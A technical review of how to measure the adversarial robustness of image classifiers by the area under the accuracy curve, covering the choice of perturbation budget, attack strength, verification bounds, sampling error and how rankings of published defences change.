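Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, give a more informative method, which finds the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on a finite dataset at a given budget:

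1. Treat each input as a point in a network, and link any group of inputs from different classes that an attacker could turn into the same picture.
2. Give each input a probability of correct classification under attack. Within each linked group, these probabilities can add up to at most 1.
3. Find the probabilities that give the highest average accuracy, using linear programming.

For three equally common inputs from different classes, the best accuracy is 1/3 if an attacker can turn all three into the same picture. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, the best accuracy is 1/2, for a classifier that may answer at random. Repeating the calculation at many budgets would give an upper bound on the accuracy curve, and the area under that bound would be an upper bound on the AUAC. The full calculation can take too much computation for large datasets, so Dai and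 colleagues also developed faster approximations.

### When the true class changes

Distances within a dataset only show how far apart the collected pictures are. A picture of another class that isn't in the dataset may lie much closer.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes to MNIST digits that would make people label them differently. Their automated attack shifted or rotated training digits of other classes to match a test digit, chose the closest match, and changed the test digit's pixels towards it within an ℓ∞ budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

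| ℓ∞ budget | Changed by the automated attack | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The budget of 0.3 is below half the class separation in both studies of MNIST, yet perturbations within that budget could make about a quarter of the digits look like different digits to a human reader. Half the class separation is therefore an upper bound on a sensible limit, but smaller perturbations may still change the class.

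Robust accuracy still counts the original label as correct after such a change, so if a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a model that answers "5" is marked wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label on 96% of the automated examples but agreed with the human readers on only 63% of them. It agreed with the readers on 12% of the hand-made examples.

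A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on the 88% of hand-edited digits that people read differently. By the usual count, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 would be about 12%, compared with 87% for the certified network. An AUAC that includes budgets this large therefore rewards classifiers for keeping their answer when they should change it.

This also weakens the case for Binary ABS, which had a larger median minimal perturbation than Madry and colleagues' network. On digits changed by the automated attack with a budget of 0.4, Binary ABS agreed with people only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. Part of its apparent robustness at large budgets came from keeping the original label when the changed digit no longer matched it.

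The evidence for photographs is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that made a cat in an ImageNet picture look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. A random perturbation of the same size does not change what the picture shows. Addepalli and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer at 16/255, although standard adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog". They blame such conflicts for a large loss of clean accuracy. In their tests, raising the budget of ordinary PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%.

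To measure robustness at 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues used attacks that don't follow the network's gradients, since such attacks tend to preserve the image's true class. One network had 27.82% accuracy under Square Attack but 19.27% under a gradient-based attack. The higher figure excludes some perturbations that change the true class, but it may also exclude valid ones that Square Attack failed to find.

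### Other rules for choosing a limit

The table compares the limits that different rules give for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

| Rule | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations are invisible | 8/255 | Addepalli and colleagues |
| Perturbations are barely visible | 16/255 | Bouniot and colleagues |
| People can still recognise the class | 30/255 | Bouniot and colleagues |
| Half the smallest distance between classes | 27/255 or 34/255 | Yang and colleagues, Risse and colleagues |
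| Undefended models struggle | 77/255 | Kunhardt and colleagues |

Kunhardt and colleagues set the maximum budget at 0.3, or about 77/255, because many undefended classifiers have difficulty with perturbations of that size. They used the same limit for MNIST and CIFAR-10 to keep the comparison fair. But 0.3 is about a third of the smallest distance between MNIST classes and more than the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes, so the same range is much harder on CIFAR-10. Each dataset's limit could instead be the same fraction of the smallest distance between its classes.

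They also warn against setting the maximum budget too high, because the image saturates and accuracy drifts towards chance. Some of their CIFAR-10 curves rise again at large budgets. One could therefore stop where accuracy reaches chance, but each model gets there at a different budget, so the evaluator would have to apply one model's limit to all the others.

Scionis and colleagues compute the area up to the budget at which every model's accuracy is zero, so the ranking doesn't depend on ε_max, but budgets that change the true class count as much as smaller ones. If an evaluator divided these areas by the length of the range, a new model whose accuracy reached zero at twice the previous largest budget would halve every older score. The rule also fails for a classifier that always gives the same answer, since its accuracy never reaches zero. Woods and colleagues' ARA avoids this last problem,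 but it still counts accuracy at budgets where the original label may be wrong.

The maximum budget is easiest to justify when it comes from the application. Sen and colleagues describe a human inspector who removes suspicious pictures before they reach the classifier. The limit should then be the largest change the inspector would miss, which for adversarial perturbations of large photographs may be only a few pixel levels out of 255. If nobody looks at the pictures, an attacker doesn't need to hide the changes, and the more relevant limit is the point at which the original label stops being correct.

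For CIFAR-10, the human studies support a maximum budget of 16/255 more than one of 30/255. Almost half the weight in an AUAC up to 30/255 falls on budgets above 16/255, where the original label is increasingly unreliable. But 16/255 is not a sharp boundary, and the reversals show that a slightly different limit may erase a small lead. Evaluators can reduce the problem by fixing the limit before they see the results and publishing each input's minimal perturbation, so that anyone can compute the area up to another limit.

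## How is the area measured, and how far can it be trusted?

Evaluators who use the same maximum budget can still get different AUACs for the same model if their attacks differ in strength, because a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. The choice of test images adds another, usually smaller, error.

### Attacking at a grid of budgets

One procedure uses a fixed-budget attack such as PGD:

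1. Choose a list of budgets from 0 to ε_max.
2. Attack the test pictures at each budget and record the share that the model still classifies correctly.
3. Join neighbouring points with straight lines, add up the areas of the trapezoids under them, and divide by ε_max.

Each trapezoid's area is its width times the average of the accuracies at its two ends. The example below uses the ten pictures from the first accuracy curve, with minimal perturbations of 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 14 in units of 1/255. It assumes the attack never misses a harmful perturbation.

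| Budgets (in 1/255) | Width | Accuracy at the ends | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 90% and 80% | 170 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 80% and 70% | 150 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 | 70% and 40% | 220 |
| 8 to 16 | 8 | 40% and 0% | 160 |
| Total | 16 | | 700 |

The estimated AUAC is 700/16, or 43.8%. Averaging the five accuracies would give a higher figure, 56%, because three of the five budgets lie in the first quarter of the range.

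The exact AUAC is 41.9%, so the trapezoid rule is 1.9 points too high here. With nine evenly spaced budgets it gives 39.4%, which is 2.5 points too low. Since accuracy never rises with the budget, the possible error has a limit. For N intervals of equal width, it is at most

(A(0) − A(ε_max))/(2N).

If accuracy falls from 90% to zero over 16 intervals, the trapezoid rule can be wrong by at most 2.8 points.

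### Searching for each picture's minimal perturbation

The other procedure needs only one run of a minimum-norm attack:

1. Give every picture that the model already misclassifies a distance of 0.
2. Attack each of the other pictures and record the size of the smallest harmful perturbation found.
3. Replace every distance above ε_max, and every failed search, with ε_max.
4. Average the distances and divide by ε_max.

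This works because the AUAC equals the mean minimal perturbation, with each perturbation capped at ε_max, divided by ε_max. The ten distances in the example average 6.7/255, so the AUAC is 41.9%, with no error from the spacing of budgets.

A fixed-budget attack can also find these distances if the evaluator searches over budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) starts at 1/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, and then uses binary search. For a picture with a minimal perturbation of 6.3/255, a perfect attack would fail at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeed at 8/255. Six more attempts would narrow the range to a sixteenth of 1/255.

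The size of the perturbation from a single PGD run is a poor substitute for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that the PGD versions in the popular Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library use their full perturbation budget even after the label has changed. They applied PGD one small step at a time instead and stopped at the first wrong label.

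### Comparing the costs

Researchers usually measure an attack's computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. Ten-step PGD uses about 20 queries per picture at each budget, so a grid of 16 budgets takes about 320. Stronger attacks use far more. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets for each model, which used up to 7,566 queries at a single budget. Their minimum-norm ensembles used between 4,000 and 12,000 queries for the whole curve.

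A grid therefore takes much more computation with a strong attack than with a weak one. An evaluator can save some computation by starting at the smallest budget and dropping each picture once the model misclassifies it.

### Why attacks overstate the area

No attack can find a harmful perturbation smaller than the minimal one, so each distance in the average is either exact or too large. The AUAC from a minimum-norm attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the pictures tested. With a grid, the measured accuracies are also upper bounds, but the straight lines between them can fall below the true curve. Holding accuracy constant from each budget to the next guarantees an upper bound. In the ten-picture example this gives 58.8%, so a guaranteed bound from a coarse grid can be very loose.

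Running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each picture tightens the bound. Suppose one attack finds perturbations of 4, 9 and 12 (in units of 1/255) for three pictures, and another finds 6, 5 and 14. Each attack alone gives an AUAC of 52.1% up to 16/255. The smallest perturbations are 4, 5 and 12, which give 43.8%. Siedel and colleagues combine two attacks this way, and Scionis and colleagues use larger ensembles.

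### Two attacks in the 2021 study

Bouniot and colleagues measured the same defences with ten-step PGD and with 2,000 iterations of the trust-region attack. The table gives the AUAC up to 16/255 for WideResNets. The four defences used a training budget of 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, trust region | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 51.93% | 56.29% | 29.69% | 27.80% |
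| Madry | 49.37% | 52.05% | 27.27% | 27.25% |
| Mixed | 49.27% | 52.22% | 27.80% | 27.95% |
| ATDA | 46.19% | 50.94% | 28.59% | 30.15% |
| Standard | 8.80% | 11.23% | 6.03% | 5.34% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the attack changes SAT's score by 4.4 points, which is more than its lead of 2.6 or 2.7 points over Madry and mixed training under PGD. A reader who compared SAT's trust-region score with another paper's PGD score could easily rank the methods wrongly.

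On CIFAR-10, the trust-region attack gave a higher area than PGD for all five networks, although Bouniot and colleagues describe minimum-norm attacks as the most effective kind. Apart from any grid error, both figures are upper bounds, so the lower one is closer to the true area. SAT still leads on CIFAR-10 if we use the PGD figures.

On CIFAR-100, however, the lower figures are 28.59% for ATDA, 27.80% for both SAT and mixed training, and 27.25% for Madry training. SAT's lead under PGD disappears because the trust-region attack found perturbations that PGD had missed. Taking the smallest distance for each picture might lower all of these scores further, and by different amounts.

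### AttackBench: how close is an attack to the best known result?

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under equal conditions. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, allowing each attack at most 2,000 queries per image. Their software wraps the model, counts the queries and saves the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong prediction. After the last permitted query, it returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress.

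For each attack they compute the area under the security evaluation curve, their name for the accuracy curve, without dividing by the budget range. A smaller area means a stronger attack. They also construct a best empirical result by taking the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each picture. If ε₀ is the budget at which the accuracy curve for this best result reaches zero, an attack's optimality on one model is

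optimality = (A(0) × ε₀ − area of the attack)/(A(0) × ε₀ − area of the best result).

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every picture, and 0% if it finds no adversarial example within ε₀. The 2024 paper misprints the formula, using accuracy at ε₀ instead of clean accuracy. Accuracy at ε₀ is zero for the best result, so the printed formula would give weaker attacks higher scores. The paper's text describes clean accuracy, and Scionis and colleagues also use clean accuracy in their version.

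An attack with high optimality can still give an AUAC with a large error, because errors at small budgets count for less over the long range up to ε₀. Take the five pictures with minimal perturbations of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 40, and suppose an attack finds 3, 8 and 14 for the middle three and fails on the last. With ε₀ at 40, the attack's area is 13 and the best area is 11.6, so its optimality is (32 − 13)/(32 − 11.6), or 93%. But it gives an AUAC up to 16/255 of 51.3%, when the true value is 42.5%.

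AttackBench ranks attacks by their average optimality over the models. These are the two best attacks on CIFAR-10 for each norm:

| Norm | Highest-ranked attack | Optimality | Runner-up | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN | 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | APGD | 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | APGD | 97.5% |

APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, and its targeted form tries several wrong classes in turn. Both are fixed-budget attacks, which Cinà and colleagues combined with their search over budgets. The other four are minimum-norm attacks. So a minimum-norm attack is not necessarily the better choice for measuring an area, especially under ℓ∞.

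The benchmark also helps explain the 2021 results. Cinà and colleagues tested five library versions of ordinary PGD under ℓ∞ on each of the five CIFAR-10 models. PGD had higher optimality than the best version of the trust-region attack in 24 of the 25 comparisons. The trust-region attack often stopped early, after about 10 forward and 14 backward passes on the undefended model. The comparison with the 2021 results is imperfect because PGD had far more steps in AttackBench than the ten per budget that Bouniot and colleagues used.

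In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, their 2025 follow-up based on the same experiments, Cinà and colleagues warn against using a library's attack without checking it, since APGD's optimality under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% in the original code to 26% in ART. The 2024 paper attributes this to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before the search reached smaller budgets. The gap might be smaller with unlimited queries. The loss function also matters. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and a version with a different default loss scored 97%.

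Optimality is relative to the attacks tested. If all of them miss the same small perturbation, the best empirical result is also too high.

### Signs that an attack has failed

If measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack missed some adversarial examples. Suppose accuracy is 90%, 70%, 45%, 50% and 20% at budgets of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 (in units of 1/255). The true accuracy at 12/255 cannot be above 45%, so the evaluator can replace the 50% with the lowest accuracy measured at any smaller budget. Using this running minimum lowers the AUAC from 55% to 53.8%.

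Applying the same rule to each picture is better. If a tenth of all pictures are misclassified at 12/255 but not at 8/255, then 65% are misclassified at 12/255 or a smaller budget, so accuracy at 12/255 is at most 35% and the AUAC falls to 51.3%. Neither correction finds perturbations that the attack missed at every budget, so a rising curve is also a reason to run a stronger attack.

Another warning sign is high accuracy at a huge budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to make every picture the same grey, no classifier can be more than 10% accurate on ten equally common classes. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has failed.

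Gradient masking is a common reason that attacks fail. Most attacks use the model's gradients to decide how to change a picture. Some defences make these gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions, even though small changes that fool the model still exist. One of the AttackBench models has such a defence, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. The table compares this model with the undefended network under ℓ∞ attacks.

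| Attack | Optimality, undefended model | Optimality, masked model | Success on masked model with no budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 97.9% | 95.8% | 100% |
| PGD | 96.9% | 81.9% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 97.7% | 0.6% | 99.9% |

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack is one of the best attacks on the undefended model but almost useless on the masked one. The masked model's AUAC, measured with this attack alone, would be close to its clean accuracy. The attack does eventually succeed on 99.9% of the pictures, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. A test at a huge budget can expose a broken attack, but an attack that passes may still fail to find small perturbations.

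Running several different attacks, ideally including some that don't use gradients, is a better safeguard. Bouniot and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks can work even when gradients are masked, but that these attacks are slow. Their comparison didn't include any.

### Lower bounds from formal verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes a picture's label. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time and memory. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) used such verifiers to estimate critical ε, the largest budget within which the network provably keeps a picture's correct label. In theory, critical ε is practically the same as the minimal perturbation.

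Bosman and colleagues tested budgets from a fixed list, so they obtained a range for each picture's critical ε. If the verifier proves a picture safe at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the critical ε lies between the two. Capping and averaging the lower ends of these ranges gives a lower bound on the AUAC, and capping and averaging the upper ends gives an upper bound. Their distributions leave out pictures that the network misclassifies without an attack, so an evaluator has to add these as zeros.

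To save time, Bosman and colleagues ran several verification queries for the same picture at once. A proof at a large budget makes the queries at smaller budgets unnecessary, and a counterexample at a small budget does the same for larger ones. Even so, with two queries at a time on twelve small MNIST networks, the search averaged three and a half hours of processor time per picture.

The gap between the two ends grows when the verifier runs out of time or memory. The table shows how much uncertainty this can leave in an AUAC, with ε_max set to 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10. The last column divides the average gap by ε_max, and capping the distances can only reduce the result.

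| Network and training | Pictures with no result | Average gap | Largest possible gap in AUAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network, ordinary | 0% | 0.002 | 0.7 points |
| Convolutional MNIST network, adversarial | 0% | 0.053 | 18 points |
| Convolutional CIFAR-10 network, ordinary | 21.9% | 0.007 | 11 points |
| Convolutional CIFAR-10 network, adversarial | 47.2% | 0.046 | 73 points |

The gaps exclude the pictures with no result, so the full uncertainty for CIFAR-10 is even larger. Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training generally makes verification harder. Verification can therefore measure the area precisely for small MNIST networks, but it gives little information about the defended CIFAR-10 networks that researchers usually compare.

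Siedel and colleagues tried CLEVER, a method that needs less computation and estimates a lower bound by sampling gradients around each picture to predict how quickly the network's output can change. The estimate is not guaranteed to be a true lower bound, and they found its results disappointing. Randomized smoothing does provide bounds for larger networks, but only for a modified classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of each picture.

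### Sampling error

Even with exact minimal perturbations, a different set of test pictures would give a slightly different AUAC. Each picture contributes a score between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of the scores cannot exceed 0.5. For n randomly chosen pictures, the standard error of the AUAC is therefore at most

0.5/√n.

The standard error can be as large as 5 percentage points for 100 pictures, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 pictures per model, so a 95% confidence interval could extend about 3 points on either side of their estimate.

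The error is usually smaller than this limit, which applies only when half the pictures score 0 and half score 1. In the five-picture example, the scores up to 16/255 have a standard deviation of 0.36. With 1,000 pictures and the same distribution of scores, the standard error would be 1.1 points for the AUAC and 1.5 points for robust accuracy at 8/255. The AUAC has the smaller error because pictures can receive partial credit.

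Comparing two models on the same pictures reduces the error further. The difference between their AUACs is the average of the differences for individual pictures, and a picture that is easy to attack on one model is often easy to attack on the other. If both models' scores have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(2(1 − r)/n).

With s at 0.36 and 1,000 pictures, the error in the difference between two models' areas is 1.6 points if their scores are unrelated and 0.7 points if the scores have a correlation of 0.8. Bosman and colleagues compared the critical ε values of different MNIST networks on test pictures and found an average rank correlation of 0.39, with individual pairs ranging from 0.13 to 0.72. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.39 would make the error about a fifth smaller than it is for unrelated scores. To calculate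 this error, researchers need both models' distances for each picture, not just the two published areas.

Researchers have a reason to use small samples when verification takes hours per picture. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues measured robustness as the budget that all but a chosen small share of correctly classified pictures withstand. To tell which of two networks was more robust, they needed at least 200 pictures without assumptions about the distribution of critical ε values, or about 100 if they assumed that it was log-normal. These numbers don't apply directly to the AUAC, which averages over all pictures, whereas their measure depends on the most fragile ones. Assuming a log-normal distribution is also risky for defended models, since Bosman and colleagues found that the critical ε values of most of their adversarially trained networks didn't follow one.

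In the 2021 comparison on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the sampling error in the difference between two models is at most about 0.7 points, even without pairing their results by picture. The choice of attack changed SAT's score by much more, 4.4 points. The sampling error does not include variation between training runs, which evaluators can measure only by training each defence several times.

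## Do models rank differently at one budget and over a range?

When two accuracy curves cross, the model that is more accurate at one budget can have the smaller area under its curve. The practical questions are how often this happens among real defences and whether the differences are large enough to matter.

### What is possible in theory

Risse and colleagues proved that testing two models at a finite number of budgets never establishes which is more robust at other budgets. For any two finite sets of positive budgets with no budget in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier makes fewer errors at every budget in the first set and the other makes fewer at every budget in the second.

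Their proof puts two classes far apart on a number line. In a small version with seven inputs, class A has one input at −9 and two at −13, and class B has two at 11 and two at 15. Classifier U switches its answer from A to B at −8, and classifier V switches at 8, so both label all seven inputs correctly. Each input's minimal perturbation is its distance to the classifier's boundary. For U, these distances are 1, 5 and 5 for the A inputs and at least 19 for the B inputs. For V, they are 3, 3, 7 and 7 for the B inputs and at least 17 for the A inputs.

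| Budget | Errors of U | Errors of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |

V is better at budgets 2 and 6, and U is better at 4 and 8. Over this range, moving an A input changes only U's curve and moving a B input changes only V's, so adding inputs can make the curves cross any number of times. The AUACs up to 8 are almost equal, at 76.8% for U and 78.6% for V.

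The theorem shows what can happen on data built for the purpose. It doesn't show how often the curves of trained networks cross.

### Crossings among trained networks

Risse and colleagues also used PGD under the ℓ∞ norm to test small CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and three other methods. KW trains with a provable bound on the loss. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV uses a similar penalty for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms together. The table gives the share of test images misclassified at three budgets. The last column gives the average error from 1/255 to 8/255, assuming the error changes linearly between those budgets.

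| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% | 68.4% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% | 58.6% |
| MMR + AT | 42% | 63% | 84% | 64.5% |
| MMR-UNIV | 54% | 74% | 91% | 74.6% |

Among the four defences, adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Reporting only one budget could therefore make it look like the best or the worst of the four, and all three budgets are common in the literature. The four defences rank in the same order by mean error as they do at 4/255, near the middle of the range.

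Training for one budget may cause some accuracy curves to cross. Risse and colleagues tested two published MMR + AT networks that other researchers had trained for a budget of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST. Both accuracy curves bend at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may move the decision boundary only just past that distance from many pictures. Such a network does well at its training budget but can lose its lead at slightly larger budgets.

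Few papers at the time covered enough budgets to reveal a change in ranking. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one budget, five for a handful, and five for many. Of the last five, three dealt with randomized smoothing, which produces a certified radius for each input anyway, and one derived a theoretical bound. Only one, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, measured complete curves for other kinds of defence.

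In the earlier example from Bouniot and colleagues, the accuracy curves of the two SAT networks on CIFAR-100 cross at about 5/255. The network with the higher AUAC up to 16/255 is also more accurate at 8/255, the middle of the range, but less accurate at 2/255.

Two curves can cross more than once. Dong and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training has the higher clean accuracy (87.3% compared with 84.9%). TRADES is more accurate under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but standard adversarial training leads again at 0.15 (about 38/255). The second crossing matters less, because 0.15 is more than half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes.

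### A comparison of 30 defences

Scionis and colleagues measured complete curves for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, labelled C1 to C20, and 10 ImageNet defences, labelled I1 to I10. They tested each model on 1,000 images under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, regardless of the norm it was trained for. All ten ImageNet models and twelve of the CIFAR-10 models were trained for ℓ∞. Of the other eight CIFAR-10 models, four were trained for ℓ2, two for ℓ0, one for ℓ1, and one for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together.

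Each norm has its own ensemble of minimum-norm attacks, drawn from a pool of seven methods with optional random restarts and versions that aim for a particular wrong class. The ensemble starts empty. Each step gives more queries to the attack that would raise the ensemble's average optimality most per added query, up to a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. One of the seven methods is a new version of APGD that lowers its perturbation budget after a success and raises it after a failure. It uses 7,500 of the 12,000 queries in the largest ℓ∞ ensemble.

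Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The largest ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The comparison is slightly uneven because they had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by joining its results at ten budgets with straight lines. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets alone, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

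To rank the models, they compare each one with an imaginary best defence, which has, for each picture, the largest distance that the ensemble found on any of the models. They call its accuracy curve the defense frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defense frontier.

Each area equals a mean minimal perturbation. Suppose model A has distances of 4, 10 and 0 for three pictures, and model B has distances of 6, 3 and 1. The frontier takes the larger distance for each picture, so its distances are 6, 10 and 1, which add up to 17. A's distances add up to 14 and B's to 10, so their DOIs are 14/17 (82.4%) and 10/17 (58.8%).

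A model's DOI depends on which other models are in the pool. If a third model with distances of 20, 0 and 0 joins, the frontier's total rises to 31, and the DOIs of A and B fall to 45.2% and 32.3%. A DOI of 80% is meaningful only within its pool, which is why Scionis and colleagues released a fixed set of reference models. Adding models cannot change the order of A and B, because their DOIs have the same denominator, the frontier area.

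More queries usually don't change the order either. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the models have the same order at all three query limits. A developer can sometimes reject a new defence early, since further attacks can only lower its curve. For example, at every budget under ℓ∞, C9's curve after 4,000 queries was already below C6's after 12,000.

A more serious limitation is that all seven attacks use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could receive a higher DOI than its robustness justifies.

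### Accuracy at the usual budget compared with area

Scionis and colleagues also report each model's robust accuracy at the usual budget for three of the norms, so the two rankings can be compared directly. Spearman's rank correlation is a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Without ties, the formula for n models is

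1 − 6 × Σd²/(n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, one model moves three places and five models move one place each, so Σd² is 14 and the correlation is 1 − 84/990, or 0.92.

The table gives the correlations calculated from the results with 12,000 queries. It also gives the number of model pairs that accuracy and DOI rank in opposite orders, out of 190 pairs for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet.

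| Dataset and norm | Budget | Rank correlation | Reversed pairs | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 0.991 | 4 | 2 places |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 28 | 11 places |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 12 | 0.995 | 2 | 1 place |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.92 | 4 | 3 places |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 2 | 1 place |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 40 | 0.98 | 2 | 1 place |

In five of the six cases, accuracy at one budget ranks the models in nearly the same order as the area under the curve. The agreement is weaker among the top models. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, C4 leads at 8/255 with 67.9%, followed by C19 with 67.8% and C6 with 66.7%. By DOI, C6 comes first with 87.7%, ahead of C4 with 83.8% and C19 with 83.7%.

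The area also separates models that fail completely at the usual budget. C14, C15 and C16 all have 0% accuracy at 8/255, but their DOIs are 1.3%, 10.3% and 13.5%.

CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 is the exception mainly because of two models. C8 rises from 14th place by accuracy to third by DOI, and C9 rises from 15th to seventh. They account for 19 of the 28 reversed pairs, and without them the correlation is 0.97.

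| Model | Training norm | Accuracy at 0.5 | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 59.5% |

C8 and C9 are the only models with ℓ1 training in the pool. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, they are less accurate than many of the models with ℓ∞ training, but their accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows.

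The geometry of the norms may explain this. An ℓ1 budget of 12 allows an attacker to change twelve values over their full range, which gives an ℓ2 size of √12, or about 3.5. ℓ1 training can therefore expose a network to changes that are large under ℓ2 and concentrated in a few values. ℓ∞ training at 8/255 only includes changes spread thinly over the picture, with an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74. This explanation fits the results, but Scionis and colleagues didn't test it by training otherwise identical networks under different norms.

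C8's third place also depends on computing the AUAC without a maximum budget. Stopping at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 would give less weight to the part of the curve where C8 does best, so C8 would probably rise less in the ranking.

On ImageNet under ℓ∞, I3 falls from first place by accuracy to fourth by DOI. Its first place was fragile, because at 4/255 it classified 541 of the 1,000 pictures correctly and I9 classified 540. But I3 was also 2.8 points more accurate than I4, which has a higher DOI (79.5% compared with 75.0%).

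*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), the source of I3, studies an alternative to adversarial training that doesn't attack the network during training. The method penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the input on unperturbed images, so that a small change to an image has little effect on the loss. The table uses AutoAttack to compare this method with adversarial training on the same architecture.

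| ℓ∞ budget | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% |

The network with the gradient penalty starts slightly ahead, then falls further behind as the budget grows. In a separate PGD test up to 32/255, the gap kept widening above budgets of 4/255 but stayed below ten points. A gradient describes the loss close to the original picture, so penalising it plausibly helps most against small changes. If I3's curve has the same shape, its lower rank by area is to be expected.

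At the usual budget of 4/255, I3 is 8.8 points more accurate than I1, but I1 overtakes it at larger budgets, and their DOIs are almost equal at 75.0% and 74.1%. Scionis and colleagues present this as the only ℓ∞ pair they observed crossing beyond the usual budget. Their tables imply other ℓ∞ crossings but don't show where they occur. In eight ℓ∞ pairs, one model is more accurate at the usual budget but the other has the larger area, so their curves must cross.

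### Why many rank changes hardly affect the area

Scionis and colleagues describe rankings at a single budget as highly unstable. When they ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. But between the ranking at the usual budget and the ranking by the DOI, only C8 and C9 move five or more places among those CIFAR-10 models, and only I3 moves two or more among the ImageNet models.

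The two findings are compatible because ranks show the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them. At very small budgets, accuracy is close to clean accuracy, which may differ little between models. At very large budgets, most models misclassify almost every picture. If ten models each classify between 1 and 10 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, a difference of a few pictures can move a model from last place to first.

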